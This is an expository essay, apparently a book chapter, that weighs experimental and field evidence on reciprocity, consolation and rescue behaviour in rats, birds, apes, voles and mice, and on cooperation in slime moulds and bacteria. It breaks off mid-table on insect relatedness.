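Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, trained 19 female rats to pull a stick that delivered food to another rat. Each rat then spent five days as the receiver. In one round she met three strangers that pulled for her, and in another she met three that didn't, although she still got the same number of oat flakes after each session. The next day she could pull for a rat she had never met. Rats pulled 21% more often after being helped, with a median of 0.86 pulls a minute compared with 0.71. When alone in the cage, they pulled only 0.29 times a minute, whether or not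 they had recently been helped. So receiving help had made them more helpful, not just keener to pull sticks.

This is generalised reciprocity, since the new rat had done nothing to earn the favour. Kinship and by-product benefits can't easily explain it, because the new partner was the same unrelated stranger in both rounds. The effect was modest, though, because even rats that had received no help pulled more than twice as often as they did when alone.

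Rats help more when the partner is the one that helped them. Rutte and Taborsky report that in a follow-up experiment, females were about 50% more likely to help a past helper than to help a stranger after others had helped them. (Schweinfurth and Call describe the same advantage as "over 20%".)

Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, made the task harder. Each of 24 females met four unfamiliar rats on four successive days. In one version the first three pulled food in for her and the last did not, and in the other only the last one did. On the fifth day she met one of the four again and could pull for it. Of the 24 females, 21 gave more food to a rat that had helped them than to one that hadn't, whichever day they had met, which suggests they weren't just relying on their most recent experience. The females also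 started pulling sooner for helpers, after a median of 7 seconds compared with 107 for the others.

This experiment has a weakness that the 2007 one avoids. Kettler and colleagues used the rats that had pulled most often in training as helpers and those that had pulled least often as non-helpers. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways, such as liveliness or eagerness for food, and the test rats could have been responding to those differences. Memory of past help is still the more likely explanation, given the other rat experiments.

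Researchers also disagree about whether rats match the amount of help they receive. Schweinfurth and Call wrote in 2019 that neither male nor female rats do so. Two years later, Kettler and colleagues described rats as "closely matching" the help they had received. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.49 between the number of rewards a rat got from a helpful partner and the number it gave back, which was typically 1.5 lower. This relationship is loose and doesn't imply that rats count. A more generous partner could leave a better impression, which could lead the rat to pull more for it. Rats also give more oat flakes to a partner that has supplied banana, which they love, than to one that has supplied carrot. Attitudinal reciprocity, the mechanism Schweinfurth and Call favour for rats, can explain all of these findings.

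Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, note that most controlled experiments on reciprocity involve trained behaviour or help that demands very little of the helper. Pulling a stick takes little effort, and the rats were trained to do it. They had also already practised taking turns with a cage-mate in dozens of sessions. Leimar and McNamara accept that rats become somewhat more helpful after receiving help, but say that nobody knows how much this matters to rats in nature.

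The researchers mention in passing that rats that had lived together for more than a year and a half seemed not to have formed bonds with particular companions. If so, an animal can meet the same individuals every day, remember which of them have been helpful and repay them without becoming attached to any of them. This counts against the idea that repeated dealings reliably turn partners into friends.

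### Superb starlings

The best evidence from the wild comes from superb starlings, which live in groups of 7 to 60 on the savannah of central Kenya, where the rains are unpredictable. Several pairs in a group breed at once, and as many as 16 other birds help a pair by feeding its chicks and defending the nest. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from 40 breeding seasons over 20 years, covering 410 nests in nine groups and more than 12,000 visits to those nests. Researchers had ringed 1,175 birds to tell them apart, and saw 563 of them helping.

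Starlings favour their relatives. Helping rose by 76% when relatedness between helper and breeder increased from 0 to 0.19. But most birds in a group are not close kin, and helpers also gave a lot of help to non-kin. On days when a bird could choose between the nests of kin and non-kin, it helped at a non-kin nest about 39% of the time. Particular birds also kept helping the same unrelated breeders rather than choosing among them at random.

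In most species where adults help at the nest, a young bird helps for a while and then breeds, so breeders have no chance to return the favour. Starlings move back and forth between helping and breeding. Of 329 birds followed for their whole lives, 73% switched more than once. Earl and colleagues found 528 pairs in which one bird had helped the other and later bred while the other was present and not breeding, so the other could have returned the favour. They saw this happen in 142 pairs, or 27%. The gap between giving and receiving help averaged 272 days.

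Birds in reciprocating pairs also helped each other at a rate 242% higher than other pairs, or 169% higher after allowing for kinship. A second analysis, which accounted for which birds were around and how likely observers were to see them, led to the same conclusion, so proximity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Help from a particular partner predicted what a bird gave that partner far better than the total help it had received from the group, so the birds were not just passing on help from anyone to anyone.

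By-product benefits are harder to rule out. Starlings in larger groups survive better and raise more young, so a bird gains by helping any breeder in its group, related or not. None of the 91 resident females that Earl and colleagues followed ever bred in the group it was born in, so none could get help at a nest of its own there, but 55% of the help they gave went to non-kin. Something other than returned favours must explain that help, and the benefit of a larger group is the obvious candidate. Group size doesn't explain why other starlings prefer certain partners, since any breeder's chicks enlarge the group. But a bird might have its own reasons for wanting a particular partner to do well, and Earl and colleagues say that only experiments can separate such motives from reciprocity.

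In *New Study Shows That Birds Form Bonds*, an article from Columbia University, where several of the researchers work, Shea (2025) describes starlings as helping with the expectation that the favour will eventually be returned. The data don't show what starlings expect. The same data could come from a bird that had grown fond of a companion, or that found the companion's nest a familiar place to visit.

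### Chimpanzees, bonobos and mice

Apes often trade grooming and support in fights, but they rarely trade food for food. Benozio and colleagues suspected this was because apes see food as something to compete for, and that they might still return a gift that looked deliberate. In their apparatus, an ape could pull one strip to feed itself and its neighbour, or another to feed only itself. With no history between them, apes chose the generous option 58% of the time, which is close to chance. Then ten chimpanzees and two bonobos each watched a partner choose twice before taking a turn. The researchers had rigged the apparatus so that the partner could only be generous, or only selfish, while appearing to choose freely.

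When a partner had been generous, the apes chose to feed both themselves and the partner on about 75 to 80% of turns, roughly as often as four-year-old children in a similar game. When the partner had been selfish, they did so about half the time, which was less often than they had earlier. The children were much harsher, and 22 of 24 refused to give a selfish partner anything. Control tests showed that the apes were not just copying the side their partner had picked.

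The sample is small, and the rise after generosity was only just statistically significant. The ape also got its own piece of food whether or not it did the favour, so the favour counts as prosocial behaviour but is little evidence of what an ape would give up for a partner. The pairs were unrelated, so kinship does not explain the result, and the partner sat in a separate compartment and could not take the food. Benozio and colleagues suggest that dominance usually hinders food exchange among apes. Only the group's alpha male behaved differently from the rest.

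Chimpanzees don't appear to keep track of how much grooming they owe each other. Phelps, Ng and colleagues timed more than 150 hours of grooming among 26 chimpanzees at Chester Zoo in England (*Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay*, 2018). If a chimpanzee began grooming its partner while the partner was still grooming it, the two groomed for similar lengths of time, but the times no longer matched if it began after a pause. Phelps and colleagues also found no sign that the chimpanzees used a new bout of grooming to make up for an imbalance from an earlier one in the same observation session.

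An earlier study of wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast found that grooming between two partners grew more even over periods of up to 22 months. Phelps and colleagues warn that this could happen without any repayment. Suppose two chimpanzees take turns and each turn's length is random, with many short turns and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). After one turn each, their totals will differ on average by half of all the grooming they have done. After 100 turns each, the average difference will be only about 6%, because the long and short turns cancel out. Even totals over many months are therefore weak evidence that chimpanzees repay each other. But the failure to match times after a pause is evidence only against calculated reciprocity, since a chimpanzee that grooms its friends because it likes them has no reason to keep track of time.

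One favour mice do is to groom a stressed companion, which calms it. In *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, Sun, Hong and Wu (2026) briefly restrained male mice, then let some have contact with a partner while others could only see, hear and smell one through a mesh. Each mouse later met a different companion that had just been restrained. The mice that had been allowed contact groomed this companion more than the other mice did. They did not groom unstressed companions more than usual, and tests the next day found no lasting difference in their own anxiety. Reducing the mice's sense of touch while they were being comforted weakened the effect.

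The male mice did not favour the partner that had comforted them. In a separate experiment, they groomed it about as much as other males had groomed a new partner, which fits generalised reciprocity. Having given comfort made no difference to later grooming, and females showed no effect, perhaps because they received much less grooming. All the mice came from a single inbred strain and were almost genetically identical, so the experiment can't show whether mice would pass comfort on to non-kin. Mice that had never received comfort also groomed a stressed companion more than a calm one, so the basic response does not depend on having been comforted.

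### Rare, or hard to detect?

Earl and colleagues checked how long they would have had to watch the starlings to detect each pattern. The preference for kin was clear after 3 breeding seasons, but reciprocity took at least 27 to detect. A researcher who stopped after ten years, a long field study by most standards, would have concluded that starlings help their relatives and don't return favours.

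Reciprocity is harder to detect than a preference for kin, mostly because it takes more observations. Researchers can detect a preference for kin from many pairs of birds if they have a fair idea of who is related to whom, but to detect reciprocity they have to see the same two birds help in both directions. The typical helper and breeder appeared together on only one day in 20 years. Relatives also return each other's favours, and researchers in a short study will attribute all of that help to kinship. Dustin Rubenstein, who leads the starling project, told Shea that reciprocal helping probably occurs in many animal societies that nobody has watched for long enough.

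That may be true, but it is a prediction. A short study that fails to find reciprocity is weak evidence against it, but still doesn't support it. We can't get a rate from the count of 160 species either, because it leaves out species that researchers tested properly without finding reciprocity, and it mixes very different kinds of evidence. Many kinds of animals probably do help more after receiving help. Far fewer cases combine an unrelated partner, a real sacrifice and good controls. The vampire bats are the strongest of these, but even there, as Carter and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has clearly shown that an animal in a long-standing bond makes its help conditional on getting help back.

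### Reciprocity and caring

Carter and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle whether bats reciprocate. Researchers would prevent one member of a pair from returning favours and see whether its partner became less generous. If the partner stopped giving, that would be strong evidence of reciprocity, and a sign that its concern did not extend to a companion that could no longer return the favour. If it kept giving for months, strict reciprocity would look doubtful and affection more likely, although the bat might still have a selfish reason to keep its companion alive.

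The clearest demonstrations of reciprocity are therefore often the weakest evidence of caring. The flycatchers refused to join neighbours that had failed to help only because researchers were holding them captive. The refusing birds could not have known that, but a bird that joins only those that joined it would treat an injured neighbour the same way as a lazy one, whatever the reason it stayed away.

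Carter and colleagues note that strongly bonded animals show less sign of short-term give and take, and Schweinfurth and Call find the same in people, who keep closer track of favours with strangers and business partners than with friends. Perhaps an animal tests a new partner with small favours, comes to like it, and then stops checking. Reciprocity could then lead to an attachment that outlasts the favours. But the attachment would still have come from a history of good treatment, so it wouldn't benefit a stranger who had always been too weak to help.

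## Do animals that comfort and rescue others care about them?

When a chimpanzee loses a fight, a bystander will sometimes come over and put its arms around the loser. De Waal and van Roosmalen (1979), in *Reconciliation and consolation among chimpanzees*, called this behaviour "consolation" after watching a colony at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. Bystanders typically embraced the loser, while former opponents typically kissed when making up. A loser has little to offer at that moment, so comforting it looks kinder than returning a favour. But the word "consolation" suggests that the contact relieves the loser's distress and that the bystander wants it to. Observers see only the contact, so they need other evidence for both claims.

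### Comfort after a fight

Chimpanzees touch each other often, so a friendly contact after a fight may have nothing to do with the fight. Researchers therefore compare the period after each fight with a similar period on a day without one, as de Waal and Yoshihara (1983) did in *Reconciliation and redirected affection in rhesus monkeys* to study whether monkeys make up. An observer follows the loser for a fixed time, usually ten minutes, and notes when a bystander first makes friendly contact. On the next possible day, the observer watches the same animal for ten minutes at the same hour, when there has been no fight. The pair of observations is called "attracted" if contact came sooner, or only, after the fight, and "dispersed" if it came sooner, or only, on the day without one. If fights make no difference, there should be about as many attracted pairs as dispersed ones.

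Fraser and Bugnyar (2010), in *Do Ravens Show Consolation?*, collected 152 such pairs from hand-reared ravens in an Austrian aviary. For the average loser, 38% of pairs were attracted and 15% dispersed, so bystanders were responding to the fight. Bystanders had closer relationships with the loser than with the aggressor, which counts against the idea that they were making peace on the aggressor's behalf. Losers attacked bystanders no more than usual, which suggests that bystanders weren't trying to appease a loser looking for someone else to attack. Consolation was also more common after violent fights, when the loser was probably more upset. It may carry some risk, since another raven attacked the consoler soon afterwards in 6 of 64 cases.

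Fraser and Bugnyar didn't measure how distressed the losers were, though. They also didn't record calls, so they couldn't rule out that bystanders were sometimes answering a request for company. After they accounted for how often two ravens were friendly anyway, only relatives were especially likely to console each other.

Wild jackdaws belong to the same family of birds, but *Wild jackdaws respond to their partner's distress, but not with consolation* (Hooper, Meekins and colleagues, 2021) found that males noticed when their mates were stressed and tended to visit them less and be less affectionate. Jackdaws mate for the long term, and each partner's reproduction depends heavily on the other's, so Hooper and colleagues had expected to find consolation here if anywhere. This counts against the idea that such dependence is enough to produce comforting. It doesn't show that the males were indifferent,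 since a wild bird whose mate is alarmed may have good reason to keep watch or stay away from the nest.

The largest body of evidence still comes from chimpanzees. In *Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities*, Webb, Romero and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 3,000 conflicts among 44 chimpanzees over nearly a decade. Bystanders were more likely to console relatives and close companions. Some chimpanzees also consoled consistently more than others, and general friendliness did not fully explain the difference. For the 22 animals the researchers followed from one stage of life to another, earlier and later tendencies to console had a correlation of 0.61.

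Infant chimpanzees consoled more than adolescents or adults did. Clay and de Waal (2013), in *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, likewise found that juveniles consoled more than adults did among 36 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If comforting required a sophisticated understanding of another's mind, it should increase with age. Webb and colleagues suggest that young chimpanzees may be less choosy about whom they approach, or may run less risk because older companions protect them.

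It is less clear whether consolation reduces stress. Koski and Sterck (2007), in *Triadic postconflict affiliation in captive chimpanzees*, compared 643 matched pairs of observations on victims and 576 on aggressors. They found no evidence that consolation reduced stress, whoever offered it, and bystanders consoled aggressors as often as victims. Fraser and Bugnyar cite one other test in chimpanzees, which found that it did. Romero and de Waal (2010) also favour stress relief over the peacemaking and self-protection explanations. The disagreement matters less for motive than it might seem, because people can fail to cheer up a friend they care about, or cheer someone up by accident without caring about them.

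### Elephants, and monkeys that don't console

Elephants rarely fight within their herds, so Plotnik and de Waal (2014), in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) reassure others in distress*, studied distress from any cause. They watched 26 elephants, most of them apparently unrelated, at a camp in Thailand and recorded 84 occasions when one showed alarm by spreading its ears, raising its tail, trumpeting or rumbling. Other elephants soon came and touched it with their trunks, most often on the genitals or in and around the mouth. The average distressed elephant received 7.5 of these first contacts within a minute, in total across its episodes, compared with 0.44 in the control periods. Bystanders approached the distressed elephant far more often than it approached them.

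The observers could tell what had upset the elephant, such as a dog or a helicopter, in only 12 of the 84 cases. In the others, the bystanders may have been reacting late to the same thing and bunching together for safety. Plotnik and de Waal therefore call the behaviour "reassurance" instead of consolation. They still think the elephants were attending to one another's feelings, because the bystanders directed their touches at the animal that had shown distress first.

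Many animals that live together don't console each other. *Monkey see, monkey feel?*, a paper on marmosets, reports that bystanders comfort victims in some primates, including chimpanzees, bonobos and Tonkean macaques, but not in others, including Japanese macaques, baboons and lemurs. Fraser and Bugnyar mention that Japanese macaque mothers didn't console even their own young after a fight, and showed no sign of distress. Japanese macaques and baboons meet the same companions every day for years, so their failure to console counts against the repeated-interaction hypothesis. But Plotnik and de Waal point out that in monkey societies with strict hierarchies, it may be dangerous to be seen with a victim. A monkey might care but not dare to act, although that wouldn't explain why the macaque mothers seemed calm.

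### Prairie voles

Field observers can't control what a bystander knows or feels, but Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016) could in *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, a study of prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. They separated two voles that lived together and gave one of them five mild electric shocks, each paired with a tone, over 24 minutes. The other vole neither saw nor felt the shocks. When the two met again, the unstressed vole started grooming its companion sooner, and groomed it for longer, than after a separation without shocks.

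The grooming helped: shocked voles that rested alone for five minutes were more anxious than usual in a maze, while those that spent the time with their companion behaved normally. The shocked voles didn't groom their companions more, so being upset doesn't by itself make a vole groom more.

The helpers also came to share their companions' stress by perceiving it, which is called emotional contagion. When a clear, perforated barrier kept the two voles apart, the observer's level of corticosterone, a stress hormone, rose. Differences between the stressed voles' levels accounted for 82% of the variation between their observers' levels. Observers that could touch their companions showed no such rise, perhaps because grooming calmed them too.

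Burkett and colleagues then blocked the voles' receptors for oxytocin, a hormone that voles and humans both inherited from distant ancestors. After they injected the drug into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, voles still groomed their companions as much as usual at ordinary times, but no longer groomed them more when the companions had been shocked. Blocking the receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that studies have linked to empathy in people, had the same effect, while blocking them in a neighbouring region had none. Because the drug removed the response to distress without reducing ordinary grooming, this suggests that voles don't console merely because they like grooming.

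Meadow voles, which are closely related to prairie voles, didn't groom stressed companions more than calm ones. They mate promiscuously and don't form lasting groups, and only the mother cares for the young, for a short time. Prairie voles of both sexes care for the young, and grown offspring may stay to help. Burkett and colleagues conclude that consolation appears "only under particular social and evolutionary conditions", which amounts to the specific-pressures hypothesis. However, meadow voles lack both stable companions and shared care, so either hypothesis would predict the difference.

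### The trapped rat

Comforting takes little effort and many animals groom each other anyway, but freeing a trapped companion requires a more unusual action. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate trapped in a narrow tube. The door opened only from outside, when the free rat pushed hard enough to tip it over, and nobody had trained the rat to do this. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat hadn't opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway so that one of the rats could finish opening it, and the researchers didn't count that as a rescue.

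By the last days, 23 of the 30 rats with a trapped cagemate were regularly opening the door within minutes, compared with 5 of 40 control rats. The controls had an empty tube, a tube with a toy rat in it, or an empty tube and a free cagemate behind a screen. The rescuers took about seven days on average to learn. At first they froze when the door fell over, but later they went straight to it, pushed it up with their heads and were no longer startled, so they seem to have been opening it on purpose. All six females became regular openers, while about a third of the males didn't.

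In another version, nine rats faced two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. By the second half of the experiment they opened both equally quickly, whereas rats given a choice between chocolate and an empty tube opened the chocolate much sooner. The rescuers could have eaten all the chocolate, since they had previously eaten more than seven chips in one meal, but on average they ate 3.5 and their freed companions ate the other 1.5. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues call this sharing, and it occurred in about half of the trials. The rats may simply not have kept a loose companion away from the food.

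The rats in the original experiment showed no preference for freeing their companion before going for the chocolate, but the story has become more flattering in retelling. The review *Animal empathy reconsidered* offers a test case, adapted from the experiment, in which a hungry rat frees its friend first and only then goes for the chocolate.

Not every social animal helps in this kind of task. Hoffmaster and Vonk (2016), in *Dynamic Duos?*, tested 12 Jamaican fruit bats in all 66 possible pairs. A bat in one compartment could break a light beam to open a trapdoor under the other compartment, letting its companion rejoin the colony. The bats had already learned to break the beam to let themselves out, but they broke it no more often when the other compartment held a companion than when it was empty.

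This is weak evidence that fruit bats don't care. The researchers calculated that the test had only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The would-be rescuer was also shut in for the full five minutes whatever it did, and it may not have understood that the beam now helped only its neighbour. It also isn't clear that the neighbour was very upset. Hoffmaster and Vonk made its compartment smaller halfway through the study, partly to make the compartment more stressful.

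### Do mice revive each other?

In 2025 two groups reported that mice pull the tongues of unconscious companions. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, put an anaesthetised mouse in a cage with an alert one. The alert mouse sniffed and groomed the other, licked its eyes, and above all tugged repeatedly at its tongue with its teeth. The anaesthetised mice could right themselves sooner after this treatment than when left alone. When the researchers pinched anaesthetised mice, pinching the tongue woke them sooner but pinching a paw or the back didn't, so the tugging does help. Males did it as much for strangers as for cagemates, while females did it less for strangers.

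Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, examines the other experiment, which W. Sun and colleagues published in *Science*. The mice in that experiment pulled at the mouths of unconscious and dead companions but mostly ignored "sleeping" ones, which also seem to have been under anaesthetic. The researchers had laid the unconscious and dead mice on their backs, a position mice rarely take, and the sleeping ones on their bellies. Arakawa thinks the odd posture and open mouth may have been enough to prompt ordinary grooming and the removal of debris, so the mice may not have recognised that a companion was in trouble. The video analysis also couldn't always distinguish licking or biting from contact with the face.

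Arakawa adds that mice sometimes kill and eat other mice, so anyone who thinks they pull a companion's tongue to save it should also think they kill with murderous intent. That comparison is a bit unfair, since an animal can care for some companions and attack others, as people do. The objection about posture is much stronger. Cao and colleagues report that their mice did not pull the tongues of dead companions. This counts against posture as the whole explanation if the bodies lay in the same position, but it also conflicts with the result in *Science*. Researchers could resolve this by laying unconscious, sleeping, dead and awake mice in the same positions, with their mouths closed.

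### Five possible motives

When an animal frees or comforts a companion and the companion benefits, the helper may have been curious, wanted company, or wanted to end something unpleasant for itself. It may have become afraid because the other was afraid, and acted out of that fear. Or it may have wanted the other to be better off. These motives can operate together, and each requires more of the helper than the one before.

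Curiosity is a serious alternative explanation for why mice free trapped companions. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes the behaviour to interest in the restraining device. Researchers can separate curiosity from a desire for company by varying what is in the tube and continuing until the novelty has worn off. In the rat experiment, only one of eight rats came to open the tube regularly when it held a toy. Rats kept freeing cagemates for weeks after the tube had become familiar, but they gradually stopped opening an empty one.

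Wanting company is harder to rule out, because opening the door gave the free rat a playmate. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested this by letting the trapped rat leave only into a separate arena. They gave nine free rats either a tube holding a cagemate or an empty tube for 29 days, then the other for 27 days. The rats opened the door for a cagemate even though they couldn't join it, and eventually stopped opening it when the tube was empty. But all nine had first learned to open the door when doing so did bring them together, so the sight or smell of a trapped cagemate might have revived an old habit. A cleaner test would use rats that had never been rewarded with contact for opening the door.

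Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first taught rats to open the door of a tube, then trapped a cagemate inside. The rats opened the door sooner and more often for a cagemate than when the tube was empty. This indicates that they wanted the cagemate out, but they would have done the same if they only wanted company. A better test is to compare a distressed companion with one that isn't distressed. Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues (2022), in *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, did this by putting one vole in water and letting another open a door to a safe area. Voles got faster at opening the door over the sessions when their companion was soaked, but not when it was dry. If they had only wanted company, they should have got faster for a dry companion too.

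The helper may instead want to end its own discomfort. A trapped rat can be unpleasant to be near, as a car alarm is. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues recorded alarm calls in about 15% of sound samples taken with a trapped cagemate, compared with 3–5% with an empty tube or a toy. They considered the calls too rare to explain the rescues, but smells and movements could be unpleasant too. The same explanation would also fit an experiment by Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues, described in *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025). Rats tended to choose a lever that gave them only food over one that gave them food but also shocked a neighbour. They avoided the harmful lever less when it gave three pellets and the harmless one gave only one.

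An animal can dislike a companion's distress calls without sharing the distress. To distinguish annoyance from emotional contagion, researchers could play recorded distress calls and give the listener a switch that silences them, then see whether it still helps a companion that is trapped but quiet. They can also check whether the helper's state follows the companion's, as it did in the prairie voles. Even then, contagion explains why an animal is upset but not why it helps, since a rat that catches its companion's fear may freeze instead.

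Testing whether a helper is concerned for its companion, or only shares its fear, requires giving the helper a way to escape. An experiment could offer the helper two doors, one that frees the companion and one that leads to a quiet place where the helper can't see, hear or smell it. An animal that wants only to feel better should take whichever door is easier to open, while one that wants its companion to be safe should free it even when leaving is easier. None of the rescue experiments described above included such a choice. A rat that left would not necessarily lack concern, since it might forget the companion once it was out of sight, but a rat that stayed to help would be good evidence of concern.

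### Carers that feel better afterwards

Two experiments from 2026 bear on this last step. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) injected the main pain-causing component of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it couldn't lick itself. Its cagemate groomed it vigorously for about 15 minutes and licked the injured spot. When the injection also contained a local anaesthetic, the cagemate did less of both, so it was responding to the pain and not just to a fresh wound. The cagemate's attention soon declined, but it gave a second mouse in pain as much care as the first, so tiredness didn't explain the decline.

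Caring also seems to relieve the carer. Mice that could see, hear and smell a companion in pain but couldn't touch it had more stress hormone in their blood than mice that could touch it. Among pairs that were together, the more one mouse groomed and licked the other, the lower both mice's hormone levels were after half an hour. A drug that blocks part of the stress response made the carers groom and lick less.

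Geng and colleagues traced the behaviour to a chain of brain regions. Cells in the hypothalamus release vasopressin, a hormone related to oxytocin, onto cells in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Those cells connect to a region involved in reward. Mice without the relevant vasopressin receptor shared less of their companions' stress and gave less care. Mice unable to make oxytocin gave normal care, unlike the prairie voles, which needed working oxytocin receptors. When the researchers switched on the amygdala cells with light, mice immediately groomed their companions, even healthy ones, but focused their licking on the neck only if it was injured. With no companion present, they still made licking movements.

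All this fits both the idea that mice help in order to feel better and the idea that they care about their companions, because a mouse that cared would also be upset by its companion's pain and calmer once it had helped. The drug experiment shows that stress helps to drive caregiving, but not what the mouse is trying to achieve. Similarly, a tranquilliser might make a parent slower to get up for a crying baby, but that wouldn't show that the parent only wanted quiet.

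Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, argue that a test of altruistic helping should impose a measurable burden on the helper. They placed three pups on the far side of a pool, because mice dislike water, and tested ten mothers and ten virgin females that had lived with the mothers since before the pups were born. The mothers did worse as the water deepened from 0 to 3 to 20 millimetres. The virgins, which were unrelated to the pups, coped better and surpassed the mothers in the deepest water, though they were clumsier and dropped pups more often. About half the animals in each group still carried pups back at 20 millimetres, so the difference was one of degree. The mothers had also been more reluctant to enter the water when no pups were there, so their poorer performance doesn't mean they cared less.

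In a later version, the researchers shut the pups in tubes with paper lids and trained the virgins to open them. Every mouse that opened a tube then carried pups back, which suggests they wanted the pups and weren't just interested in the tubes. A mouse that only found the pups' distress unpleasant could have stayed away, though it might still have heard or smelled them. But the hardship a mouse will accept shows how strong its motive is, not what kind it is. A mouse might cross cold water for the pleasure of having pups in its nest, just as people go to great trouble for things they enjoy.

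### What "caring" can mean

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that rats free their cagemates to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", which leaves open whether the rats act out of concern or to relieve their own distress. Self-relief is also hard to rule out in people. Someone who gives money to a beggar may want the beggar to eat, or may want to stop feeling bad. Asking doesn't settle the matter, because people don't always know their own motives and like to think well of themselves.

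The psychologist C. Daniel Batson tried to separate concern for others from the wish to relieve one's own distress, using the kind of test still needed in research on rats. Participants watched a person who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take that person's place. Some were free to leave early, while others would have to keep watching if they didn't help. Those who felt little sympathy tended to leave when they could, but those who felt a lot tended to help even when leaving was easy. This is good evidence that people don't help only to escape an upsetting sight. They might still have helped to avoid feeling guilty, since anyone who left would know that the shocks were continuing.

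So an animal that feels better after helping another may still care about it. If Soares is right about human empathy, some of what we call caring in people begins as our own distress, and it counts as caring because the distress is about someone else and we deal with it by helping them. In that modest sense, the prairie voles and the mice in Geng's experiment probably care about their companions. Their stress rises with their companion's, they do something that relieves it, and general friendliness doesn't explain why they do it. The trapped-rat experiments also suggest caring, but less clearly, because the rats may simply want company. The tongue-pulling mice may only be responding to an open mouth.

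Kindness also requires valuing the other's welfare for its own sake. An animal moved only by shared distress would ignore a companion that was in danger but looked calm, and would be just as content to stop noticing the suffering as to end it. Nobody has shown that rodents would behave differently. Their concern is also narrow. Prairie voles groomed strangers as much as companions when nothing was wrong, but gave stressed strangers no extra attention. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) found in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* that rats free strangers only if the strangers belong to a familiar strain. The voles did comfort unrelated cagemates, however, so their comforting depended on having lived together rather than on kinship.

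## Can animals and microbes cooperate without caring?

A rat that frees its companion could have any of several motives, and it is hard to tell which. Microbes have no nervous system and presumably no motives, yet some of them die in ways that benefit their neighbours.

### Amoebas and bacteria

*Dictyostelium discoideum*, a social amoeba or "slime mould", usually lives as separate cells that eat bacteria in soil and leaf litter. When the food runs out, about 10,000 to 100,000 cells gather into a slug, which can crawl towards light and heat. The slug then turns into a ball of spores on a thin stalk, up to a few millimetres above the soil. The stalk cells die. They make up about 20% of the cells according to *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater*, and 20–30% according to *Kin Discrimination Increases with Genetic Distance in a Social Amoeba*.

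A strain that contributed less than its share of stalk cells would leave more spores whenever it mixed with other strains. Stalk formation persists because the cells that die are usually close relatives of the spores, and often genetically identical to them. When they are identical (r = 1), Hamilton's rule favours dying whenever the spores gain more than the cell loses. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* notes that relatedness is high in natural populations, and that when researchers mix strains, the cells separate more if the strains are less genetically similar. Variable proteins on the cell surface seem to be responsible. Amoebas that evolved in the laboratory under low relatedness lost the ability to form stalks and spores, as *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* reports.

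Most multicellular organisms avoid this problem by starting life as a single cell, which makes all their cells nearly identical genetically. Our own skin cells die to protect the rest of the body, and nobody thinks they care about the cells they protect.

Bacteria help one another by sharing iron. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which can infect people, releases molecules called siderophores that bind scarce iron, and any neighbour with the right receptor can absorb the iron. Making siderophores uses resources, so a "cheat" that absorbs the iron without making any siderophores can grow faster than the producers around it. Producers outcompete cheats when each population descends from one clone, because the iron goes to other producers. But cheats win when several clones share a population, according to *War and peace*, a review of how microbes interact during infections.

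Griffin, West and Buckling (2004), in *Cooperation and competition in pathogenic bacteria*, tested relatedness together with the scale of competition. Suppose five tubes each start from a producer and grow to 100 million cells, while another five each start from a cheat and reach only 20 million. If the experimenter pools all the tubes and draws the next generation from the mixture, competition is global, and producers will make up 500 of every 600 cells, or 83%. If the experimenter instead takes the same number of cells from every tube, competition is local, and producers stay at 50% despite growing more.

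In the experiment, high relatedness and global competition favoured producers, and relatedness mattered less when competition was local. So living among relatives isn't enough to favour helping them if those relatives are also the main competitors.

The same conflict occurs in soil and ponds, where Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, found bacteria that make little or no siderophore living alongside producers in many communities. The cheats had genes for several kinds of receptor, which let them use other strains' siderophores. Producers made different types of siderophore that only some cheats could use. This cooperation doesn't benefit an infected patient. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains that shared siderophores help the bacteria multiply, so closely related bacteria tend to make their host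 sicker.

### Why worker insects don't breed

Insects have nervous systems, and some live in the most cooperative societies known. Ants, termites, honeybees and some wasps are eusocial, meaning that most members of a colony do not breed and instead work for the few that do.

Ants, bees and wasps also have an unusual system of inheritance called haplodiploidy. Males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one set of chromosomes, while females develop from fertilised eggs and have two. Since a father has only one set to pass on, all his daughters get the same genes from him. Full sisters share all of the half that came from their father and, on average, half of the half that came from their mother, so r = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Because a brother has no father, he shares none of the half his sister got from hers and, on average, half of the half she got from their mother, so r = 1/4.

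The table shows how closely related a worker is to others when the queen has mated with one male, and when ten males have fathered equal shares of the queen's daughters.

| | One father | Ten fathers |
|---|---|---|
| **Own son or daughter** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
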